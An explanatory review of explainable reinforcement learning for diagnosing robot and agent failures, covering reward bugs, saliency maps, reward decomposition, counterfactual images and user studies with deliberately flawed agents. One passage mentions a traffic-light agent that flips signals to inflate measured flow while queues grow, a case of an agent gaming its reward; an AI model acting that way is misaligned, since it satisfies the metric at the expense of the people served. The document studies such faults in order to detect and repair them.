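# Explainable AI and human diagnosis of errors in robots and reinforcement learning agents

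## Policies, failures and the steps from detection to repair

Explainable reinforcement learning is the study of how to show people why a learned agent acts as it does. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a score for the result, and adjusts to raise later scores. Roboticists also want explanations, including those whose robots learned in other ways, because when a robot drops a cup or drives into a glass door, a person has to work out what went wrong, often before anyone can fix the machine. Explanations can also help people decide how far to trust a robot or whom to hold responsible for an accident, but an explanation that serves those purposes well may be useless for repair.

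### One policy at one junction

Suppose a warehouse robot carrying a box is at a junction with two routes to the packing table. The short route takes three steps but passes close to a shelf, which the robot hits on the third step in one run out of five. The long route takes six steps and has no obstacles. The designer chooses the reward, the number the robot receives after each step: −1 for every step, a further +10 for arrival and a further −20 for a collision, which ends the run.

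A policy is a function that maps an agent's observations (here a camera image and a position) to its actions. An agent is a policy acting in an environment, either in simulation or on a physical robot. A rollout is one recorded run, with its observations, actions and rewards in order. A rollout along the long route has a total reward of 10 − 6 = 4.

The Q-value of an action is the total future reward the agent expects if it takes that action in a given state and follows its policy afterwards. For the long route it is 4. On the short route four runs in five earn 10 − 3 = 7 and the fifth earns −3 − 20 = −23, so the Q-value is 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × (−23) = 1. A policy that picks the action with the higher Q-value takes the long way round. The general formula is

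Q(s, a) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

where s is the state, a the action, r₁, r₂ and so on the rewards that follow, and E the average over everything that might happen. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later; the warehouse sums use γ = 1. A real agent has to estimate these values from experience, and its estimates can be wrong.

Now suppose the designer typed −2 for a collision instead of −20. The short route is then worth 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × (−5) = 4.6, more than the alternative's 4, so the agent takes it and hits the shelf in about one run in five. The training code works and the Q-values are correct for the reward the designer supplied. Someone who watches the rollouts will see the collisions but can't tell from them that the penalty is missing a zero.

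### Written plans, learned policies and VLAs

Many industrial robots run a plan that a person wrote. Two common forms are the finite state machine, a set of states with rules for moving between them, and the behavior tree, a branching list of checks and actions that the robot runs through repeatedly from the top. In *Comparison between Behavior Trees and Finite State Machines*, Iovino, Förster and colleagues (2024) hold that such plans must be readable so that people can monitor and debug them. An engineer who finds the robot in the wrong place can look up which check failed and what the plan prescribes next. The engineer can't read a neural network this way, because its behaviour comes from many numerical weights tuned by training, and usually no single weight stands for a rule such as "keep clear of the shelf".

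A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a type of learned policy. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a system that requires camera images and a natural-language instruction as inputs and directly generates control commands. This definition excludes systems in which a language model only selects from a set of ready-made skills. Developers typically start with a model trained on images and text from the internet, then tune it on recordings of robots at work. One VLA, π0, produces its movements in batches, at up to 50 movements a second.

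Diagnosis is harder in vision-language-action models (VLAs) for two reasons. First, older autonomous systems keep perception, planning and control in separate modules, whereas *MANGO* (2026), a paper on testing VLAs, describes them as encoding images, the instruction and the robot's own joint readings in one shared representation. Unless the designers add an intermediate step, as some recent hierarchical VLAs do, an engineer has no place to check whether the system located the cup before the arm reached for it. Second, a VLA that learned only by copying demonstrations has no reward or Q-values, so explanation methods that depend on them do not apply. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a report on work with a UR5 industrial arm, describes modular systems as easier to interpret and control, but adds that they typically handle only predefined tasks and need extensive engineering for new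 ones.

### Where the cause can lie

A collision looks much the same whatever caused it. Engineers sometimes draw a fault tree, a diagram that branches from the failed task down to its possible causes. Most of these causes fall into six broad areas.

A robot with a flawless policy can still fail because of its hardware or sensors. In 2022 the inclinometer on the Mars helicopter Ingenuity, which measures the direction of gravity before take-off, failed. The flight computer needs that reading to start its calculations, and without a fix the helicopter would have stayed on the ground indefinitely, according to Space Explored's *ingenuity makes flight 29 after fixing a dead sensor* (2022). Moving parts fail too. *Failing Gracefully* (2026), a paper on limiting the harm from robot breakdowns, gives degraded joints and malfunctioning actuators (the motors that drive the joints) as examples.

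In a perception failure, the sensor works but the system misreads its data. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) describes a camera-guided robot in a simulated office that ran into glass doors and featureless walls. When perception is a separate module, the log may show which module failed, so nobody has to interpret a network to find out. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) reproduces one error message from a vision model that could not locate a ring, and another from a planner that found no feasible way to carry out its only candidate grasp.

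Iovino and colleagues describe a planning failure in which a robot has to fetch a cube and put it down at a delivery point, but its behavior tree checks whether the robot is at the delivery point before checking whether it has the cube. The robot drives to the delivery point, fails the cube check, and starts off to fetch the cube. As soon as it leaves the delivery point, the first check fails and the tree sends it back. This repeats indefinitely unless the two checks are swapped. A learned policy can also make planning errors, even though it contains no written plan. *Body and Soul* (2026), which adds a supervising model to existing VLAs, separates decision errors, such as reaching for the wrong object or losing track of the order of steps, from failures of physical execution. *Guardian* (2025), a system for detecting manipulation failures, similarly distinguishes errors in the plan from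 failures to carry out a step of a correct plan.

The missing zero in the warehouse example is an error in the reward. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, propose a collection of deliberately broken agents, several of which have faults of this kind. One controls traffic lights and flips the signals back and forth, which inflates the traffic flow per second while the queues grow. Another agent, in a small grid world with treasures worth 1 and 10, has a related fault: its discount factor γ is set to 0.3 instead of 0.99. A large treasure five steps away then counts for 0.3⁴ × 10, or about 0.08, instead of about 9.6, so the agent goes to the nearest small treasure.

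The collection also includes an agent whose code has no bugs but whose training did not cover the situation it faces. It learned to cool a data centre in summer weather and then has to do so in winter.

Finally, the cause of a failure may lie in the environment. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic signals across San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff. Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in requests created a backlog and the delayed responses added to the congestion. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that the taxis froze and caused traffic jams. The designers had provided for a dark signal, but so many at once overwhelmed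 the system.

These categories overlap. One could also classify the blackout as bad design of the confirmation procedure, and the winter data centre as a case of unexpected states of the world. The label matters because it determines whether the engineer examines the hardware, the reward function, the training data or the operating procedure.

### From noticing to fixing

Detection means noticing that a run has failed or is failing, and diagnosis means identifying the cause. A repair is a change to the policy, its training, its inputs or its surroundings that is meant to remove that cause. Someone then has to check that the repair did remove it.

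*Body and Soul* points out that a detector can flag a robot's repeated failed grasps as they happen without showing how to recover. Recovery also leaves the fault unrepaired. An operator can save the run by taking over and completing the grasp by remote control, but the robot will still fail at the next one.

Diagnosis needs care because failures cascade. A crooked grasp may cause a robot to drop a cup twenty seconds later. *F4R* (2026), a method by which robots improve from their own failed runs, therefore searches each failed run for the earliest visible failure. It records the operation that went wrong first, the visible outcome (such as a slip or a collision) and the factors in the scene that bear on it, such as friction, lighting or clutter. An outcome such as "the cup slipped" only describes an event, while a factor such as "this cup is smoother than any in the training data" proposes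 a cause and suggests a repair.

Engineers completed every step from detection to repair on the Mars helicopter Ingenuity. They knew that its inclinometer had failed and that they could not replace it, but the helicopter had other accelerometers in the unit that tracks its motion in flight. NASA describes a software patch that intercepts the bad data from the failed sensor and substitutes an estimate from the working ones. The estimate is somewhat less accurate, but the engineers judged it good enough for a safe take-off. Controllers validated the patch, and Ingenuity then flew 179 metres. The flight was a real test of the repair, but under only one set of conditions. A fuller check also looks for new problems. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026), a study of robots that both drive and handle objects, uses its diagnoses to choose changes and then tracks how the mix of remaining failures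 shifts.

A technician can diagnose a robot's error correctly and still be unable to repair it. Suppose a warehouse robot starts hitting shelves, always on its left. The technician replays several rollouts, checks the sensor readings and sees that the left distance sensor reads "clear" even when a shelf is a few inches away. If the manufacturer no longer makes the sensor, she can't replace it. The policy was trained with two working sensors and would need retraining to drive safely with one, but she doesn't have the weights, the training code or a simulator. She can slow the robot down or keep it out of narrow aisles, but the policy will still respond to the false reading in the same way.

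Rachum and colleagues expect that even a programmer who receives a plain description of the fault will sometimes fail to restore full performance, because a fix can be harder to implement than to identify. A developer can also repair a fault without diagnosing it, for example by retraining on more varied data and seeing the collisions stop without learning what caused them.

### Who can change what

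A supervisor is anyone who watches over the agent and may correct it. Developers have the most control because they can change the reward, training data, weights, software and choice of sensors. In *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024) describe how different people are involved in an agent's development, learning, evaluation and deployment. Specialists in reinforcement learning define the problem and the reward. Domain experts, such as foresters for a forestry robot, give feedback during training and help decide whether the agent is ready. End users work with the agent after it is deployed, and want explanations quick enough not to interrupt them.

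An operator can stop the robot, take control, change its route or speed and send it for maintenance. In *xSRL*, Shefin, Rahman and colleagues describe how people in this position must judge whether the agent is behaving correctly or is malfunctioning and needs someone to intervene. Waymo's remote staff could answer a car's request for confirmation. The lasting change was a fleet-wide software update from the company, as Smart Cities Dive reported.

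A lay user beside the robot can do less. They can move a chair that blocks its path, switch on a light or press the stop button. If the robot runs a VLA, they can also reword the instruction, which is one of the policy's inputs. An explanation such as "I can't see the cup because the box is in front of it" is useful to them, while a list of active units in the network gives them nothing to act on. Even skilled developers may have little more control over a policy than an operator does, if their firm builds on another company's proprietary policy and they cannot access the weights.

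### Faithful and plausible explanations

Suppose a warehouse robot always turns left at a junction, and an attached text generator explains that it turned because the left aisle was clear. The aisle was clear, and a human driver might have turned for that reason. But the robot's policy is responding to a blue lamp, which hung above the packing table on the left throughout training. If the lamp is moved to the right, the robot turns right and hits a shelf.

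The generated sentence is plausible. A faithful explanation matches what caused the policy's behaviour, whether or not it sounds convincing, and in this case it would name the lamp. A developer who believes the sentence will inspect the obstacle sensors, while one who knows about the lamp will add training runs with the lamp in other places. Retzlaff and colleagues use the word "fidelity" for how truthful an explanation is to the model. They describe measuring it by deleting one input feature at a time and checking whether the output changes as much as the explanation's importance scores imply. Their survey also warns that some explanations mislead people and create false trust.

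A faithful explanation is still not enough for a repair. In the case of the blind sensor, "the robot drove on because the reading on the left was clear" describes the policy faithfully, but the fault is in the sensor. Rachum and colleagues predict that such explanations will sometimes do harm by reporting a true symptom and drawing the developer's attention away from its cause.

They also propose a demanding standard: "to understand a mechanism is to be able to fix it when it breaks." They concede that this is a partial view of understanding, but it makes understanding measurable, for instance as a repair score, the share of lost performance that a repair recovers. One can then judge any explanation method by whether explaining a failure leads to a better system. The fair comparison is the no-explanation baseline, the result that the same person or program reaches on the same task with the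 same access but without the explanation.

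## Saliency maps and reward decomposition for a single decision

Once a supervisor has found the step at which a run went wrong, they can ask which parts of the observation affected the action and what the agent expected to gain from it. A saliency map is an image that marks the parts of the observation that most affected the action. Reward decomposition shows what the agent expected to gain by splitting its Q-value into one part for each kind of reward. The main early experiments on both methods date from 2017 to 2020 and used video games and chess, not robots.

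### Blurring one patch at a time

A simple way to find out whether a policy depends on something in an image is to hide it and see whether the output changes. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) did this in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* with agents that play Atari games from the screen image. At each step, such an agent's network gives every possible action a raw score, converts the scores into probabilities, and estimates the future reward.

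The method starts by blurring a small patch around a point (i, j) of the current image:

I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

Here I is the original image and A is a blurred copy of all of it. M is a mask that is strongest at the chosen point and fades to 0 around it, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The result is sharp everywhere except near (i, j). The network then runs again on the altered image, and the saliency of the point is half the squared change in the action scores:

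S(i, j) = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

where π(I) is the list of raw scores. Greydanus and colleagues repeated this for every fifth pixel in each direction and enlarged the result to the size of the screen. They made a separate map for the estimate of future reward in the same way.

The warehouse robot that turns towards a blue lamp might score left at 2.0 and right at 1.0. If blurring the lamp changes these scores to 1.2 and 1.4, the lamp's saliency is ½ × (0.8² + 0.4²) = 0.40. If blurring the shelf lowers the score for left to 1.9 and leaves right unchanged, the shelf's saliency is ½ × 0.1² = 0.005. The map then has a bright patch over the lamp and almost nothing over the shelf.

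Blurring a patch is more complicated than painting a grey square over it, but it avoids adding sharp edges and a new colour that the network may react to. An older family of methods hides nothing and instead calculates how the output would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. These methods are fast, but the change they consider may not correspond to anything that could happen on the screen, and Greydanus and colleagues found the resulting maps hard to read.

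The researchers tested their saliency maps on agents with a known flaw. They added "hint pixels" to the top of the screen, whose brightness showed the move an expert agent would make, and trained agents to copy the expert. Control agents had the same training but with random values in those pixels, so they had to learn from the game itself. The researchers couldn't tell the flawed agents from the control agents by watching them play, but the flawed agents' maps highlighted the hint pixels.

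To test whether other people could see this too, the team showed 31 students videos of one flawed agent and one control agent playing Breakout, a game in which a paddle bounces a ball into a wall of bricks. Without saliency maps, 35.5% of the students picked the control agent as the one with the more robust strategy. With the maps, 58.1% did, and the share who picked the flawed agent fell from 48.4% to 25.8%. Every student watched the plain videos first, so a second viewing may account for some of the gain. The test also favoured the maps, because the flaw involved a strip of the screen that contained nothing a sound agent would use.

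One example in the paper is closer to ordinary debugging. In Ms. Pacman, a maze game in which ghosts chase the player, several half-trained agents kept running into ghosts. Their saliency maps highlighted the corridors but not the ghosts. This led the researchers to check the reward, and they noticed that an agent received zero when a ghost caught it, which the maps didn't show. They left it to future work to use such insights to guide agents.

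### Scoring the chosen action

Hiding an object can change a policy's output for reasons that have little to do with the action in question. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a chess position in which the program Stockfish moves a bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it changes the expected reward of every move, so the earlier methods mark it as important. Removing a certain black pawn leaves the bishop move as good as it was but makes another move more attractive, and the formula from Greydanus and colleagues also counts that change.

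Puri and colleagues' method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), changes the score and leaves the choice of perturbation open, as *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) points out. In chess the team removed one piece at a time, and in Atari games they used the same kind of blur as before. SARFA first converts the Q-values into shares that add up to 1, and measures how much the share of the chosen action â falls when the state s becomes the altered state s′:

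P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) / Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

Suppose three moves have Q-values of 2, 1 and 0, and removing the queen lowers each by 5. Comparing the chosen move's Q-value before and after the removal gives a difference of 5, so the queen is marked as important. But the softmax probabilities of the moves stay at 67%, 24% and 9%, so Δp is zero and a method that uses Δp does not mark the queen.

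The other part of the score deals with cases like the pawn. SARFA works out the shares again among the remaining moves only, and measures how far the alteration shifts them. The measure, D, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard distance-like quantity that is 0 when two sets of shares are identical. It then sets

K = 1 / (1 + D)

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

K is 1 if the other moves keep the same standing relative to one another, and it falls towards 0 as their relative standing changes. S is the harmonic mean of K and Δp, so it is low whenever either is low. A piece therefore gets a high score only if removing it hurts the chosen move in particular and has little effect on how the other moves compare with one another.

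A poor saliency map can make people do much worse than having no map. Puri and colleagues gave fifteen chess puzzles to forty club-strength players (rated 1600 to 2000). The players solved 57% of the puzzles without a map, 72% with SARFA maps, 41% with maps made by Greydanus and colleagues' method, and 25% with maps that compare the chosen move's Q-value directly. The paper's text describes the Q-value maps as marginally better than no map, but its table contradicts this.

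It's less clear what the 72% means for diagnosis. The maps explained correct moves by a very strong program, so a good map worked as a hint to the solution. When a supervisor is looking for a fault, the agent's action may be wrong. The advantage also didn't carry over to a harder question about Ms. Pacman agents. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025), people who used SARFA maps to pick an agent's goal were right 22.5% of the time, against 25% for guessing.

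Puri and colleagues also describe some limits of SARFA. It works by removing information, so it can't mark the importance of an empty square, though an empty line of squares often matters in chess. The same problem arises when a robot drives into an aisle because the aisle is clear. SARFA also tests features one at a time. If a robot can recognise the packing table by either a lamp or a sign beside it, hiding only one may not affect its decision, and the map will then highlight neither.

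### Testing the stories people tell about the maps

A saliency map shows which parts of the image a policy is sensitive to, but people usually infer more from it than that. When the map of a Pong agent marked little besides the agent's own paddle, not even the ball, Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent was exploiting a predictable opponent with a precise series of moves. They may well be right, but the map alone doesn't establish this, and they could have checked by changing the opponent.

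Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims of this sort from 11 papers. In all 46, researchers treated the marked areas as what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also explained its behaviour. Only three claims had more direct experimental evidence, and the Pong claim was not one of them. One of the three concerned a Ms. Pacman agent whose maps suggested that it had memorised positions. The researchers put an extra pellet next to a path from its training, and the agent followed the path without eating the pellet.

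Atrey and colleagues then ran their own tests, using versions of two Atari games in which the experimenter can set the position of every object. In Breakout, strong agents often knock a tunnel through the wall of bricks so that the ball gets behind it and scores quickly, and saliency maps highlight the tunnel. To test whether this means the agent has learned to aim at tunnels, the team shifted the whole wall sideways, tunnel included. If the agent recognises tunnels, the shifted tunnel should be about as salient as the original. Instead, the tunnel became less salient when the wall moved left and more salient when it moved right, and moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern. Saliency therefore depended heavily on the tunnel's position, which weakens the map as evidence that the agent aims at tunnels. The experiment doesn't settle whether the agent does aim at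 them, because the team didn't measure where it sent the ball.

They took two more hypotheses from Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure, so perhaps the agent used the score to keep its place along a memorised route. To test this, they froze the displayed score, made it count down, reset it to zero now and then, or replaced it with random numbers. The agent's reward changed in every case, typically because the agent died early. Yet the saliency of the score stayed close to its original course, so the map correctly showed that the score mattered but did little to show whether the agent was coping or failing.

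The other Amidar hypothesis was that enemies become more salient as they come closer, which would suggest that the agent watches for nearby danger. The researchers had this impression from watching the maps. In 1,000 recorded frames, the correlation between an enemy's distance and its saliency was weak and inconsistent, ranging from −0.30 to 0.12 across the five enemies. When the researchers moved enemies nearer or further away, the effect on saliency was close to zero.

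Part of the trouble is that the saliency formula measures how much the output changed but not in which direction. Suppose blurring the lamp had raised the warehouse robot's score for left from 2.0 to 2.8 and lowered the score for right from 1.0 to 0.6. The saliency would still be 0.40, although the lamp would now be lowering the score for left. SARFA's Δp keeps the direction, but the map still can't separate the effects of the lamp's colour, brightness, shape and position, because the same pixels carry all four. The robot also never sees a blurred lamp in normal work, so the network's response to one may be a poor guide to its usual behaviour.

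For these reasons Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to find hypotheses, each stating which concept is salient, what representation the agent has therefore learned, and what behaviour results. For the warehouse robot, the hypothesis might be that the lamp is salient, so the robot has learned to treat it as the sign of the packing table and therefore turns towards it. A technician can test this by moving the lamp, leaving the table where it is and seeing which way the robot turns, provided the move changes nothing else important, such as the lighting in the other aisle. The paper covers only three hypotheses about agents trained with one algorithm on two games, so it shows that convincing interpretations of saliency maps can be wrong, but not how often they are.

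### Splitting the Q-value by kind of reward

Even a perfectly accurate map of what influenced the robot would not show what it expected to happen. Reward decomposition does, provided that the designer built the reward from parts. If R_c is the reward of kind c, such as the penalty for a collision, then the total reward is the sum of all the R_c. The Q-value splits in the same way:

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

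Each component Q_c(s, a) is the future reward of kind c that the agent expects if it takes action a in state s. The agent has to learn the components separately. After each step it adjusts every one of them towards what it has just experienced:

Q_c(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q_c(s, a) + α [R_c + γ Q_c(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the next state, a′ the next action, γ the discount factor and α the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets the size of the adjustment. The agent chooses actions by their total value, so all the components predict the results of the same behaviour. Researchers had used such decompositions to speed up learning before Erwig and colleagues used them for explanation in 2018.

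Suppose the warehouse robot is at a new junction, and its reward has three components: progress towards the table, energy and collision.

| | Progress | Energy | Collision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 6 | −1 | −1 | 4 |
| Right | 8 | −1 | −4 | 3 |
| Left minus right | −2 | 0 | +3 | +1 |

The robot goes left. Compared with right, it loses 2 on progress and gains 3 on collision, and energy makes no difference.

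A supervisor can read the whole table when there are three components, but with twenty they would want a shorter explanation. The minimal sufficient explanation is the smallest set of advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. Here the disadvantages add up to 2 and the advantage on collision is 3, so collision alone explains the choice. If left also had an advantage of 1 on energy, the explanation would still be collision alone. If the advantages were 1.5 on collision and 1 on energy, neither would outweigh the disadvantages by itself, so the explanation would need both.

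Suppose the supervisor walks down the right-hand path and finds that it is safe, so the robot's collision estimate for that path is wrong. If the true value for right were −1, as it is for left, the total for right would be 6 and the robot should have gone that way. She could not have identified this error from a recording of the robot turning left, because a robot might prefer the left path for many reasons.

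Decomposition would also have helped with the mistyped penalty in the earlier warehouse example, where the designer entered −2 for a collision instead of −20. With a collision in one run out of five, the collision component of the short route should be about −4, but the agent would have shown −0.4. A developer who knew how often the robot hit the shelf could have noticed from this that the penalty was ten times too small.

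If the agent chooses by the sum of its components, the table faithfully explains the choice, but it doesn't show where the numbers came from. A wrong collision estimate could come from too little training on that path, a misread camera image or a quirk of the training procedure, and each would need a different repair. The explanation is also limited to the components the designer chose. For the robot that follows the blue lamp, a decomposition might show a higher progress estimate for the left, but it wouldn't show that the lamp is the reason, because no component represents the lamp.

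A developer can combine the two methods by making a saliency map for a single reward component. A map of the collision value for the right-hand path might highlight a dark patch of floor, which would suggest that the network mistakes a shadow for an obstacle. The developer could then test this by changing the lighting.

### What people learned from maps and reward bars

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested this combination on 124 students, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. The students watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which a tank must attack one of the map's four quarters each turn. The tank gains points for damaging enemies and loses points for damaging friends. The agent had separate Q-value components for six kinds of reward, such as damage to an enemy fort or the destruction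 of a friendly one.

One group saw only the game and the score. A second also saw saliency maps, a third also saw bars showing the components for each possible action, and the fourth saw both the maps and the bars. To make the maps, the researchers changed one property of an object at a time rather than blurring the image, for instance by turning a friend into an enemy or a large fort into a small one, and measured the change in a component. This avoids some of the ambiguity of pixel-based maps, since each map concerns a named property.

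At each of 14 decisions, the students predicted what the agent would attack before seeing its action and the explanation. At the end, they described in writing how the agent worked. The researchers graded these descriptions to assess each student's mental model, meaning their understanding of how the agent worked. Four basic ideas, such as that the agent tries to maximise its score, were worth 25 points each, with small bonuses for further details and small deductions for mistakes.

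Only the group that saw both explanations scored significantly higher than the group that saw neither (p = 0.005). The team plotted the scores without listing the averages, but the statistics in their longer account, *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020), imply a gap of about 23 points. The standard deviation within a group was about 31 points. With the groups pooled, students who saw reward bars scored higher than those who did not (p = 0.012), while the difference for saliency maps was not significant (p = 0.086).

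The reported tests don't directly compare students who saw both explanations with those who saw only reward bars, so they don't show that both together are better than reward bars alone. Engineering students also made up 66% of the group that saw both explanations and 39% of the group that saw neither. This difference probably matters little, because studying engineering had almost no correlation with scores overall (0.08), but it calls for some caution about the exact size of the gap in scores.

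The predictions were less encouraging. Their accuracy varied widely from one decision to the next, and no group improved with practice. At three of the 14 decisions, the students with both explanations did worst and those with none did best. At one of these, the agent attacked the enemy with the lowest health. A student with no explanation guessed this for that reason, while another with both explanations tried to weigh health, allegiance and everything else on the screen and got it wrong. Students with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. Those who saw reward bars also rated the task as more mentally demanding than those who saw only saliency maps.

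The reward bars seem to have drawn some attention away from the game. Students whose only explanation was the bars referred to the current state of the game in an average of 9.1 of their 14 predictions, compared with 11.6 for students without explanations. A supervisor who studies the bars and stops looking at the robot could miss an obvious cause of an error.

The experiment contained one real fault, which the researchers had not planted. The agent predicted large penalties for harm to friendly units even for many attacks on enemies, although once trained it never seemed to attack a friend when it had another option. Eight of the roughly 62 students who saw the reward bars noticed that the agent was predicting penalties without good reason, and none of the other students did.

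None of this showed the students the cause, which the researchers found by examining the training algorithm. During training, the agent sometimes attacked at random to explore, and occasionally hit its friends. The algorithm, SARSA, estimates the value of the agent's behaviour including these random attacks. Exploration stopped after training, but the agent's estimates still included penalties for accidents that would no longer happen.

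## Counterfactual explanations and the detection of flawed agents

A counterfactual explanation describes something that did not happen, such as a change that would have made a warehouse robot turn the other way. A saliency map can show that the robot's turn depends on a blue lamp, and reward bars can show the reward the robot predicted for each route, but neither shows what would have changed the turn.

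Suppose the robot that follows the lamp turns left at the junction. A supervisor might ask what would have had to be different for it to turn right. The answer is a changed state, such as the same junction with the lamp on the right. She might instead ask what would have happened if the robot had turned right anyway. The answer is then a predicted run, which might end with the robot hitting a shelf.

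Suppose the policy π chooses action a in state s. A changed state is a state s′, as close to s as possible, in which π chooses another action a′. A predicted run starts in s, forces the agent to take a′ and then lets it follow its policy. The supervisor can learn from the changed state what the policy's choice depends on, but from the predicted run she mostly learns how the warehouse works. She therefore needs the changed state if she suspects that the robot is ignoring or misreading something.

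### Generating the changed state

Anyone who already suspects that the lamp matters can move it and see whether the behavior changes. Writing a program that finds the relevant change by itself is harder. A program could search for any change to the pixels that alters the action, but changes too small for a person to notice can flip a network's output. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) tried an existing pixel-based method and got images that were either identical to the original or covered in specks like snow, so they trained extra networks to draw a believable game image in which the agent would act differently.

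The method divides the agent's network in two. The earlier layers, A, condense the image s into a list of 256 numbers, z = A(s), called its latent representation. The last layer, π, turns z into a probability for each action.

The team recorded 25 million steps of play and used them to train an encoder and a generator. The encoder compresses a game image into 16 numbers, and the generator redraws the image from those numbers and the agent's action probabilities. With only this training, the generator would ignore the probabilities, because the 16 numbers can hold everything it needs. So the team trained another network to predict the probabilities from the 16 numbers, and trained the encoder to make those predictions as uncertain as possible. The encoder learns to leave out information relevant to the choice of action, so the generator has to get that information from the probabilities. When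 the generator is then given different probabilities, it draws the same scene with the parts that matter to the action changed.

The remaining problem is which probabilities to supply. Setting the wanted action to 100% can produce poor images, because the agent may never be that certain. The method therefore searches for a nearby internal state in which the agent favours the other action. It does this in a compressed version of z, with 128 numbers, which the team trained so that nearby points stand for similar and realistic internal states:

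z_w* = arg min { ‖z_w − E_w(A(s))‖² + log(1 − π(D_w(z_w), a′)) }

E_w translates z into the compressed space and D_w translates it back. The first term grows as the search moves away from the original state, while the second falls as the wanted action a′ becomes more likely. For example, raising the probability of a′ from 0.2 to 0.7 lowers the second term from −0.22 to −1.20, so the move reduces the sum if it adds less than 0.98 to the first term. The generator then draws the counterfactual image from the new probabilities and the original 16 numbers, and the program highlights what has changed.

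On a scale from 1 to 6, thirty people rated the realism of these images at 4.0 on average, compared with 4.97 for real game images. Small objects such as bullets sometimes vanished. One image from a submarine game contained two submarines, which never happened in the training data.

### A Space Invaders agent blind to its own ship

Olson and colleagues then tested whether the images help people find a faulty agent. They trained two agents to play Space Invaders, in which a ship at the bottom of the screen shoots at approaching aliens from behind barriers. For one agent, they masked the part of the screen that shows the ship, so its input never included its own position. The two agents had almost the same average score. The team had rejected other flaws because viewers could spot them too easily. For instance, an agent that couldn't see bullets hid under the barriers for most of the game.

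The 60 participants were not experts in machine learning. Half saw the generated images, and the other half saw nearest-neighbour images, which are real frames from the game. To find each frame, a program searched 25 million recorded steps for those where the agent had acted differently, then picked the one most similar to the current step in the agent's latent representation. These frames often differ from the original in many ways besides the agent's action, such as the number of aliens.

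Participants played the game for five minutes and watched each agent play one full game. They then said which agent was malfunctioning, or that they couldn't tell, and whether it was blind to the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers. After a tutorial, they studied 20 screenshots, ten from each agent. Each screenshot appeared beside its counterfactual image and a copy with the differences highlighted, and participants ticked the objects they thought the agent was paying attention to. The program then showed them the totals of their ticks for each agent and repeated the original questions.

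| | Generated images | Nearest-neighbour images |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the flawed agent, before → after | 57% → 90% | 63% → 47% |
| Picked the normal agent | 33% → 7% | 30% → 30% |
| Couldn't tell | 10% → 3% | 7% → 23% |
| Named the flaw | 0% → 60% | 0% → 17% |

The fall from 63% to 47% could be due to chance (p = 0.14). One passage in the paper reports that both kinds of image made people significantly better at finding the flawed agent, but the paper's table contradicts this for the nearest-neighbour group. Five people in that group (17%) correctly named both the agent and its flaw, barely better than the 12.5% expected from guessing both answers.

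The paper gives the p-value for the rise from 57% to 90% as 0.0011 in one place and 10⁻⁹ in another. Both values come from a test that assumes different people gave the before and after answers. A test for paired answers gives a p-value of at most about 0.02 on the same counts, so the improvement is probably real.

People who had seen only the video did worse than chance at diagnosing the flaw, which meant naming it. Before the explanations, 36 of the 60 people had picked the right agent, but none of them named the ship, which was the correct answer. If those 36 had chosen among the four objects at random, about nine would have been right. Some evidently had a theory that fitted what they saw. One suspected that the faulty agent couldn't see the barriers, because the barriers had more damage on the ship's side than on the aliens' side.

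All participants saw the explanations after the video, so some of the gain might come from a second chance to think. The totals may also have helped by leaving participants less to work out. But the nearest-neighbour group also had a second chance and saw totals, and it did no better, so the images must have mattered. The study lacks a proper no-explanation baseline, in which a group would have ticked and totalled objects on the 20 plain screenshots.

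The task also suited the method unusually well. In the images generated for the flawed agent, the ship never moved, so people could find the flaw by noticing which object stayed still. The nearest-neighbour images often showed the ship somewhere else, which hid the flaw. Participants knew that one agent had a malfunction and that the answer was one of four objects, whereas a developer with a malfunctioning robot has no such list. The team also trained the flawed agent's generator with a stronger setting to make the changes easier to see.

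Olson and colleagues introduced only this one flaw and did not ask participants to repair it. A developer who learns that an agent ignores its ship still has to find out whether the cause is a masked input, as it was here, or something in the training. Participants' opinions were also a poor guide to whether an explanation had worked. All 60 said the explanations were useful, including the group that did no better with them.

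### Do the images really change the action?

A counterfactual image is supposed to make the agent take a particular alternative action, which anyone with access to the agent can check by giving it the image. Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) did this in *GANterfactual-RL* with the same two Space Invaders agents. Images made by the earlier method produced the intended action in 18% of cases for the normal agent and 17% for the flawed one, about as often as picking at random from the game's six actions would.

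The check was somewhat harsh, because the agents take four successive frames as input and the team gave them four copies of one frame, which removes all motion. But the team's own method reached 70% and 53% on the same check.

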